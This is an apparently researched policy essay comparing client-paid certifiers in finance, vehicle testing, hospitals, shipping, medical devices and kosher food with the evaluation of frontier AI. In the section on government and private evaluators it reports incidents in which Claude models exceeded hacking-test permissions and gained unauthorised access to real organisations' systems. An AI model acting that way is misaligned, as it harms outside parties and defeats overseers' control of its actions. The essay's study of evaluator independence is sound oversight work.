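S&P faced both Fitch and Egan-Jones in the American corporate bond market. Its ratings became looser as Fitch grew, if Becker and Milbourn are right, and tighter after Egan-Jones arrived. The product and most of the investors were the same, so the most obvious explanation for the difference is who paid the competitor. Bond issuers paid Fitch, so it could take S&P's clients, while investors paid Egan-Jones, which could only damage S&P's reputation with them.

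The insurance case shows that payment is not the whole explanation. Baghai and Becker suggest two others. One is that a little competition may help while more does harm, as insurance went from one agency to two and corporate bonds went from two to three. The other is that consumers use insurers' ratings to choose life insurance, while bond ratings mainly serve professional investors.

That second difference is puzzling because one would expect professionals to be harder to fool, but they were not always well informed. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones. Where S&P had the strongest commercial reasons to please a company, its ratings were about a fifth of a notch more generous, and investors did not allow for this in the prices they paid. Professionals may also care more about whether a rating meets the legal threshold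 than about the risk. Many bond issuers needed only to meet that threshold, whereas a strong insurer had customers to impress.

Complexity makes a rating harder for outsiders to check. A listed company publishes accounts, so Egan-Jones can rate its bonds without the company's cooperation. A CDO's rating depends on information that the bank can withhold. The CDO market also had few clients. In Frenkel's model, an agency that deals repeatedly with the same few issuers builds a private reputation with them for leniency, alongside its public reputation for accuracy. Long relationships seem to have a similar effect even in corporate bonds. Mählmann found that companies that had been with an agency for 11 years had ratings about 0.6 notches higher than similar companies that had been with it for one year, though they were no safer.

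Frontier AI resembles CDOs more than corporate bonds, because its few developers would be repeat clients of certifiers and would control access to unreleased models. An AI equivalent of Egan-Jones would therefore need a legal right to the same access as the developer's own certifier. It would also need a steady source of income, perhaps from insurers.

### The proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing which agency gave a product its first rating. Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act would have had a board under the SEC assign an agency to each new product. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation and taken past accuracy into account. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice.

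The final act replaced the amendment with a requirement that the SEC study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and proposed a public discussion rather than a new system. Griffin and colleagues noted a few months later that some observers expected little reform. The SEC held the discussion in 2013 but never created the board.

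Opponents argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved, just as Dodd-Frank was removing ratings from federal rules to reduce reliance on them. They also argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to improve their methods. The large agencies had an obvious interest in opposing the plan, but both objections were reasonable. The board could have removed an agency's reason to please the bank fairly quickly. Rewarding accuracy could also have given agencies a reason to improve, but the board would first have had to learn which ones were accurate. That may have taken years, because defaults on structured products can be slow to appear, whereas the re-checks in Gujarat followed within days.

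White prefers to reduce the legal role of ratings, so that smaller providers of advice can compete for investors who are free to ignore a bad rating. This addresses the legal benefit directly and is reasonable for bond investors, who can also hire their own analysts. It would be harder to apply to AI because, under a voluntary scheme such as Ball's, legal protection is the main reason for a developer to seek a certificate. Without it, the least careful developers would probably go unchecked.

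## Inspectors of vehicles, hospitals, ships, medical devices and kosher food

Bond ratings mainly serve investors, but safety inspection often protects bystanders, such as people who live beside a busy road. In several fields, the owner of the car, ship or factory still chooses and pays the inspector.

### Emissions tests in New York

Many American states require emissions tests for cars, and most of those states license private garages to do the testing. The motorist wants the car to pass, and the garage wants the motorist's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

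*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests carried out by 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not win customers by charging less. The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

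The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher with each extra rival. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that means roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth rival. Stations had good reason to worry about rivals, because a motorist whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

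The 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or a power company's vans, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. Nor did rivals affect the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. These results make it less likely that busy districts had higher pass rates for other reasons, such as mechanics teaching each other tricks.

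A mechanic can cheat by erasing the faults recorded in a modern car's computer just before a test. Some of the computer's self-checks then remain incomplete until the car has been driven far enough. New York allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two incomplete checks, but newer cars with only one. Competition was associated with higher pass rates for the older cars but made almost no difference for the newer ones. Newer cars fail less often, which leaves less room for leniency, but that should have shrunk the effect without removing it. More likely, the slightly stricter rule made cheating much harder.

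A government could use the same approach in AI by requiring certifiers to keep a complete, tamper-proof log of every test, which would make results harder to invent.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within two blocks, equal to only about 2% of all failures. Earlier studies, mostly of older testing methods, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently, so nearby competition seems to account for a small part of the problem. However, a station with no rival within two blocks could still lose customers to one a mile away. The study therefore measures the effect of more nearby rivals and cannot show what would happen if motorists had no choice. Bennett and colleagues also caution that they cannot definitively establish cause, because stations choose where to open.

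They argue that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but the estimates imply that new stations were more lenient than established ones only if they had at least five rivals within two blocks, and only about 6% of stations had that many. A new station's pass rate rose about four times as much with each rival as an established station's, but it started about one percentage point lower when neither had rivals.

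All this happened under active supervision. In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Supervision may have prevented much worse cheating, but it did not stop stations from responding to competition.

### Hospitals and their accreditors

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions, such as those on nursing, infection control and fire safety. A hospital can let state inspectors check it or pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, must first approve the accreditor, whose standards have to be at least as strict as Medicare's. A hospital can choose among the approved accreditors, and a certificate from any of them makes it eligible for the same payments.

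For many years, state inspectors re-checked a sample of accredited hospitals within about 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, analysed the results from 2000 to 2002 for 500 hospitals certified by the largest accreditor, now called the Joint Commission. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of the hospitals, and the accreditor had missed them at 123.

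The accreditor called the findings misleading. Its president told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. That figure is accurate but not very reassuring, because an accreditor that passed every hospital on every requirement would also have agreed with the state inspectors 98% of the time.

The accreditor had a better objection: hospitals may already have corrected the faults it found by the time state inspectors arrived. Suppose a group of hospitals has 200 serious faults and the accreditor finds 100 of them. If the hospitals fix 80 before the state inspection, 120 faults remain, including the 100 that the accreditor missed. It would appear to have missed 83% of the faults when it had missed half. The accreditor's true miss rate may therefore have been lower than GAO's figures imply. Even so, about a quarter of the 500 hospitals had serious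 problems it had overlooked.

The Joint Commission's poor record is not obviously due to competition, and it suggests that limiting competition does not by itself make a certifier strict. The Commission accredited most of the hospitals in Medicare and had little to fear from rivals, although hospitals could have turned to state inspectors instead. It also had little to fear from the government, because its authority came directly from a statute and CMS could not restrict or remove it. The re-checks had also become rarer, falling from 5% of its hospitals a year to about 1%.

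Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in 2008, and new accreditors later entered the market. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) reports that in 42% of hospital re-checks in 2019, state inspectors found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. The figure in GAO's earlier sample was about 25%. Competition can't be blamed for the whole increase, because the choice of hospitals for re-checking and the strictness of state inspectors may also have changed. For home health agencies, which can also choose an accreditor, the 2019 figure was only 8%.

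GAO also warned that these percentages are a poor measure of an accreditor's skill. If only 20 of 200 hospitals have serious problems and an accreditor misses every one, its rate is 10%, which looks excellent. An agency supervising AI certifiers would learn more from the share of known faults that each certifier missed. It would need to re-check enough faulty systems for that share to be meaningful.

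### Whether accreditation helps patients

An inspector can miss breaches of the rules without measurable harm to patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by states. According to *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018), the study found no association between accreditation and lower mortality. Patients with common medical conditions were slightly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days if they were treated at accredited hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

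Advocates of private accreditation can point out that hospitals that paid a private accreditor did no worse than those that state officials inspected. But hospitals choose which kind of inspection to have, and those that choose accreditation may be better run. Average mortality is also a weak test of some of the deficiencies in GAO's report, because a hazard such as a blocked fire exit may not affect a hospital's death rate unless there is a fire.

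Pellegrini (2019) criticised Lam and colleagues' choice of outcomes, arguing that researchers should judge accreditation by what it aims to improve. Pellegrini also cited a count of 170 statistical studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. However, a count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

*Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* found that deaths from heart failure and chronic lung disease differed between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by a competitor, DNV. Again, the hospitals had chosen their own accreditor, so the comparison cannot separate the accreditor's influence from that of the hospitals themselves.

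### New limits on accreditors' consulting

Some accreditors sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect, including mock inspections to prepare them for the real one. When CMS asked for opinions on this practice in 2018, about half of the 128 responses, mostly from accreditors and their clients, supported it. They said accreditors knew the requirements better than anyone and that their advice made care safer. Critics replied that an accreditor might overlook faults to make its consulting look effective. It might also exaggerate faults to sell more consulting, so a conflict of interest does not always produce leniency.

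CMS published stricter rules in June 2026, which take effect in June 2027. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility before its first inspection, during the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation period, or in response to a complaint. An accreditor may still sell consulting during most of the first two years of each period, so it could keep earning fees from a hospital it will later inspect, and could lose them if it annoyed the hospital.

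The rule also requires accreditors to keep the date of an inspection secret until the inspectors arrive. Some facilities had worked out when to expect supposedly unannounced visits, because the accreditor came in the same month every cycle or sent a bill shortly beforehand. Accreditors must also use Medicare's conditions as their minimum requirements and keep staff with ties to a facility away from its inspection. CMS (2026) adds that an accreditor must withdraw its certificate from any facility that Medicare has expelled. A facility that wants to return must first spend a period under state inspectors, so it cannot escape the expulsion by finding a more lenient accreditor.

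CMS also suspended its separate follow-up inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the American Hospital Association reports that the new rule replaces them with visits on which state inspectors accompany the accreditor. This spares hospitals a second inspection and avoids disputes about whether a fault appeared between visits. But people tend to work more carefully when somebody is watching. GAO made the same criticism in 2004, when the Joint Commission tested a new procedure with observers present. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors did not know which of their readings would be repeated. A government laboratory could assess an AI certifier's competence by watching it work, but it would need unannounced re-checks to learn how thorough the certifier was at other times.

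### Ship classification and port inspection

A classification society checks that a ship's hull and machinery meet the society's technical rules. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, and usually cannot insure or charter out the ship without its certificate. Societies also work for flag states, the countries where ships are registered. *Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective* describes a society as having both private contracts with owners and shipyards and public certification duties for governments. The same company may therefore inspect a ship on a government's behalf while depending on the owner for other business.

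An owner who dislikes a classification society's demands can move to another, which people in the industry call class-hopping. Owners can also change a ship's flag, much as a bank can change its charter. Shipping differs from most client-pays arrangements in how many other inspectors check a ship. Officials in any port it visits may board it, whatever certificates it carries. If they find serious faults, they can detain it, which stops it from earning money until the owner repairs them.

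European and North Atlantic port authorities coordinate their inspections under the Paris MoU, and Asian and Pacific ones have a similar agreement, the Tokyo MoU. The Paris MoU publishes lists, based on past inspections, that rate flags as white, grey or black and the performance of classification societies from high to very low. These ratings, along with facts about the ship and its operator, determine how soon port inspectors will return. A ship in the highest risk class can expect an inspection about every six months, while one in the lowest may go two or three years without one.

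A certificate is therefore worth less to a shipowner if the society that issued it has a poor record, whereas most of the AI proposals would give developers the same legal benefit whatever their certifier's record. An AI agency could copy the port system by re-checking developers more often if their certifier had missed faults elsewhere. But with only a handful of developers, the agency would need many years to collect as much evidence as port inspectors get from thousands of ships.

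Performance lists can also give owners a new reason to switch. In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011), Cariou and Wolff examined whether owners switched to avoid inspections. Using six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships, they found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, as were ships that had changed before.

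This looks like shopping for leniency, but it could have other explanations. A strict society may have threatened to withdraw its certificate, or the owner may have sold an ageing ship to a buyer who preferred a different flag. Some owners may have moved to a society with a better record, hoping for fewer inspections. Switching would do no harm if the new society insisted on repairs, and a society that accepted many bad ships would eventually lower its own grade. The study shows that ships that switch are riskier than average, as Rezende found with banks, but not that switching made them more dangerous.

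Later data suggest that differences between societies have persisted. *On ship Detentions* (2023) used monthly figures from the Paris and Tokyo agreements for 2010 to 2021 and found that classification society and flag were among the main factors behind detentions. Part of this may be circular, because inspectors pay more attention to ships whose society or flag has a bad record and so find more faults on them. The study also found, unexpectedly, that detentions rose with economic activity in shipping. One plausible reason is that owners put off repairs when days at sea are especially profitable.

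Port inspections miss many dangerous ships. According to TradeWinds, more than 70% of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year, though the pandemic probably made this worse. The same report describes a model that could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss, partly by relying less on past detentions and more on what ships in serious incidents have in common. Past detentions reflect the faults inspectors already look for. An AI agency that relied only on certifiers' past mistakes would likewise miss problems that nobody was already checking for.

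The leading societies have also restricted shipowners' switching between them. A society that takes over a ship from another member of their association must obtain the ship's records, and the owner must first complete overdue surveys and repairs. These rules resemble the 2009 guidance on banks, except that the certifiers wrote them.

Courts have occasionally held a classification society liable for harm to outsiders. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, about a year after moving from one major society, Bureau Veritas, to another, RINA. Its oil polluted a long stretch of the French coast. French courts held RINA partly responsible, and the country's highest court upheld that decision in 2012. The people harmed had never dealt with RINA, so the case illustrates the certifier liability in Franzoni's model. The final ruling came almost 13 years after the spill, even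 though the accident was obvious and the ship was identifiable.

### Breast implants and Europe's device certifiers

Most of the evidence on European device certifiers and kosher agencies comes from case histories. These can show in detail how a certifier failed or succeeded, but not how often that happens or what would have happened under different rules. People also tend to choose cases for their outcomes, so scandals and unusual successes get more attention than ordinary certification.

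In the EU, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer can choose a body in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to certify its breast implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010. By then, at least about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

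According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. A woman who sued the certifier argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

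TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too and that the rules did not require it to test implants. The Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

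This case is weak evidence of certifier shopping, though critics of the client-pays model often cite it. TÜV Rheinland was a well-known company with many other lines of work, and in theory such companies have the most to lose from a scandal. Nobody has shown that PIP chose it for leniency, and announced visits were normal at the time. Competition may have helped keep them normal, since a certifier that insisted on surprise visits might have lost clients. The case shows more directly that the minimum requirements for certifiers were too weak to catch a client that lied.

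An undercover investigation in 2012 came closer to testing whether a manufacturer could shop for approval. Journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* pretended to represent a Chinese company that wanted to sell an artificial hip. The company was invented, and the hip's design resembled a metal hip that its manufacturer had already recalled. The file described similar dangers. The journalists found a notified body in Slovakia that was prepared to approve the design.

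The journalists were looking for a willing certifier, so their success is weak evidence about the average notified body. But a manufacturer with a dangerous product would search the same way, and would also need only one approval to sell throughout the EU. In American corporate law, Nevada plays a role similar to that of the willing certifier.

### Tighter rules for notified bodies

The EU began to tighten supervision in 2013, when teams from several countries and the European Commission started to assess notified bodies together. This made it harder for one government to protect a lenient body at home. A regulation that has applied since May 2021 requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of riskier devices unannounced at least once every five years. They are also expected to test samples.

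The regulation lets manufacturers choose their certifier but limits their ability to shop around. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before a decision, the notified body must inform the others, and the manufacturer must disclose any earlier withdrawal or refusal when it applies elsewhere. These rules make it harder to hide a failed assessment and then try a more lenient body, but a manufacturer can still apply to the most lenient body first.

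Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, and manufacturers complained of long waits and high costs. The EU extended its deadlines in 2023 over concerns that hospitals would run short of devices, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. Stricter licensing can therefore reduce competition by leaving too few certifiers for the work. AI developers would have a strong argument for relaxing the rules if a shortage of certifiers delayed every new model.

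### Kosher certification

Kosher food complies with Jewish dietary law, which forbids pork, separates meat from dairy, and regulates slaughter and kitchen equipment. Shoppers cannot tell by taste whether a biscuit is kosher. A food company that wants a kosher symbol on its packaging chooses and pays a private certification agency, so one might expect the agencies to be lenient.

Timothy Lytton, a law professor, argues in *Kosher* (2013) that kosher certifiers are highly reliable. The book describes more than 300 certifiers in the US, serving over 12 million consumers. Only about 8% of these consumers, roughly a million people, are religious Jews, but they have a disproportionate influence. They know the agencies' symbols, ask their rabbis which ones to trust and report mistakes. Companies pay for certification largely to reach them, so a symbol they distrust has little value. Few software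 buyers study safety seals as carefully.

Attentive buyers alone do not seem to be enough to keep standards up. The kosher meat trade in early twentieth-century America was notorious for fraud, price-fixing and even murder, although many of its buyers were devout. A butcher typically paid the rabbi who supervised the shop, and could easily replace one who was too strict. Lytton credits the later improvement to independent agencies, which trained inspectors, agreed on common standards and paid the inspectors from fees charged to companies, so that businesses no longer paid their inspectors directly.

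Industrial food production gave the agencies another reason to watch one another. A factory-made biscuit may contain flavourings, oils and emulsifiers from a dozen suppliers, each with its own kosher certificate. If an agency wrongly certified the flavouring, the biscuit is not kosher, and the agency that certified the biscuit has also made a mistake. Agencies therefore examine each other's practices and refuse certificates they do not trust.

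Choosing a lenient kosher certifier costs a company sales when other agencies reject that certifier's certificates. Suppose a flavouring company sells to 100 certified factories, and the agencies that supervise 80 of them reject certificates from a lax competitor. If the company chose that competitor to save a few thousand dollars, it would lose those 80 customers. These refusals have the same effect as a public re-check that voids bad certificates, and they happen before anyone has eaten the food.

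Lytton's account is persuasive about how the system works, but less so about which part of it matters most, because professional agencies, common standards and reliance on other agencies' certificates all developed over the same decades. Many of the people involved also regard the work as a religious duty, which might keep them honest under almost any arrangement. Nobody has a complete count of how often certified food is not kosher, so the estimate of reliability rests largely on the judgement of people who know the industry.

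Other certification in the food industry has gone badly. In 2011 a private auditor working for a Colorado farm rated its melon-packing operation "superior" shortly before contaminated melons from the farm caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. Shoppers had no way of knowing who had audited the melons, and no other auditor's certificate depended on the first auditor's work.

AI certifiers could come to depend on each other as kosher agencies do. Many companies build products on another developer's model, such as a tool that summarises patients' records for a hospital. A certifier checking that tool would have to rely partly on whoever had checked the underlying model, and could refuse a certificate from a body it considered lax. The model's developer would then lose business customers, which might matter more to it than a small difference in certifiers' fees. This could work well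 for faults that would make the tool unreliable, since the tool's certifier would share the blame. It would be much less effective against the danger that terrorists might use the underlying model to design a weapon, because the hospital's tool could still work perfectly and its certifier would have no reason to check for misuse of the model.

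## How AI developers have chosen evaluators and codes so far

Developers of the most capable AI models already invite outsiders to test their models, mostly without a legal requirement to do so. These tests rarely lead to a certificate, so they differ from the certification schemes that legislatures are considering. But they show which evaluators and terms developers choose when they are largely free to decide.

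### Who checks frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the market as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, who can send a model prompts and read its replies. A few, mainly government institutes, tried deeper access, such as to internal documents or a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Evaluators usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could strongly influence when evaluators tested, what they covered and what they published. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. A customer who reads that "external experts" tested a model may not be able to find out how long they spent on it.

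The paper grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them. At the first of its four levels, the highest that current practice reaches, the auditor still takes much of the developer's information on trust. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper's many authors include Ball and staff of Fathom, METR and other organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so some of them would benefit if developers bought more audits.

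Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

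Enron provided well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the firm's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. A large evaluation firm may therefore appear independent of a developer even though the team doing the evaluation depends on that developer's business.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators: METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Accenture, a consulting firm. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they check or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would easily survive the loss of Anthropic's business. But in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to want those models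 to look safe.

Confidential contracts can also hide who paid for a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should have been more open. The test measured ability, not safety, but a safety evaluator could sign the same kind of contract.

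Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, although they may need its cooperation. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 test runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it then did in all such tests. Its report was therefore embarrassing for both the institute and Anthropic. An evaluator that depended on developers' contracts would have had more reason to keep quiet.

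Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking tests built by one evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An evaluator that cuts its costs may therefore miss faults in the model and also cause harm during a test. A buyer comparing fees would probably not notice the cost-cutting until something went wrong.

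### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models, with Anthropic's consent, and has published criticism of those reports. This is the best-documented case of a developer choosing a reviewer that criticized its work.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the previous six months. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They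 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The three METR reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the public version's overly favourable impression without revealing the examples.

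METR's access for this review was otherwise modest. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. It is therefore not strictly part of the client-pays model, and its candour is weak evidence of how a paid certifier would behave.

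METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its reasoning in an earlier review, published in May. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

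A reviewer that wanted to keep its access might criticise the argument but accept the verdict, as METR did. METR may also have been right each time. Re-checks like those in Gujarat cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody can measure this risk independently. One later finding counts against the suspicion that METR was too lenient. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

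METR published that review alongside a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

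The deeper access led to a report that outsiders could check less easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose the removal, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers must now trust METR's judgement on a question that METR itself considers very uncertain.

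Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned of this about six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra adds that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are so immature that auditors have little to verify yet, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If that is right, a certificate against this risk would for now mostly record the certifier's opinion, and a developer could choose the certifier whose opinion it preferred.

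Critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would bar many of these staff from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

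The point about access is the most serious of these. An organisation that exists to study frontier models needs access to them as much as an audit firm needs fees, so a developer can pressure it without paying it anything. METR is somewhat protected because it works with several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But if one of the four withdrew, METR would lose about a quarter of the companies it can examine from the inside.

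Outside review has also had a benefit that does not depend on the reviewer's verdict. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, while collecting records to give to METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Even a friendly reviewer can help in this way, provided the developer has to assemble the evidence properly.

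METR's case shows that a reviewer chosen by a developer will sometimes publish criticism. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because they see only the reviews that developers allow. Suppose ten developers each commission a review and can block its publication, and the four with the worst results do so. The public sees six fairly reassuring reviews and may never learn of the other four. Anthropic also promotes itself as a careful developer, so it gains more than most developers from being seen to accept criticism.

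Anthropic also did not need METR's approval to sell its models, and it lost no legal protection when METR found its evidence inadequate. If it would have lost a legal presumption worth billions of dollars after an unfavourable review, it would have had a much stronger reason to use its veto or look for another reviewer.

### Testing many versions and publishing one score

The clearest evidence of selective disclosure in AI comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site (known in 2025 as LMArena and before that as Chatbot Arena) turns the votes into scores like those used to rank chess players. Developers advertise high scores, which measure what visitors like rather than whether a model is safe.

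*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that Chatbot Arena let some large developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To show how much chance could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069.

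Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of its product and chooses the one with the highest score. If chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10), the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even though every test was run honestly. Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings shopping works the same way, except that the choice is among certifiers instead of versions of a product.

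LMArena disputed the study, replying that any developer could submit models, that it was not unfair to the others if one developer chose to test more versions, and that the researchers' simulations were unrealistic. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a rival of the developers they criticised. LMArena's first point does not address the main complaint, because a published score can mislead readers even if every developer has the same opportunity to pick its best one. New votes after the release would at least gradually correct a lucky score, as long as the developer released the version it had tested.

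Meta promoted the LMArena score of an experimental model version tuned for conversation, which ranked second on the site, but released a different version to the public. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena then changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. In safety testing, a developer could similarly have an evaluator examine a version with strong safeguards and then sell one with weaker safeguards. An evaluator can prevent this only if the certificate identifies the exact version tested and somebody checks that it is the one on sale.

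### Signing, half-signing and refusing Europe's code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on everyone who supplies general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. Since July 2025 developers have been able to meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

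More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an over-reach and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

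This is the closest AI equivalent to a company's choice of state law or accounting standards, and most of the leading Western developers chose the official code. Its requirements go beyond what they had already promised. Brundage and colleagues compared the code with the published policies of seven large developers and judged that the code fully covered deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour and information security, while the policies fully covered only information security.

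The signatures do not show that developers prefer strict rules when they are free to choose lenient ones, because refusing the code does not exempt a company from the Act. The European Commission had also said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. Signing was probably easier than refusing for a developer that would have to do most of the work anyway. Companies on Germany's New Market were in a similar position, since the exchange had ruled out the lenient option before they chose.

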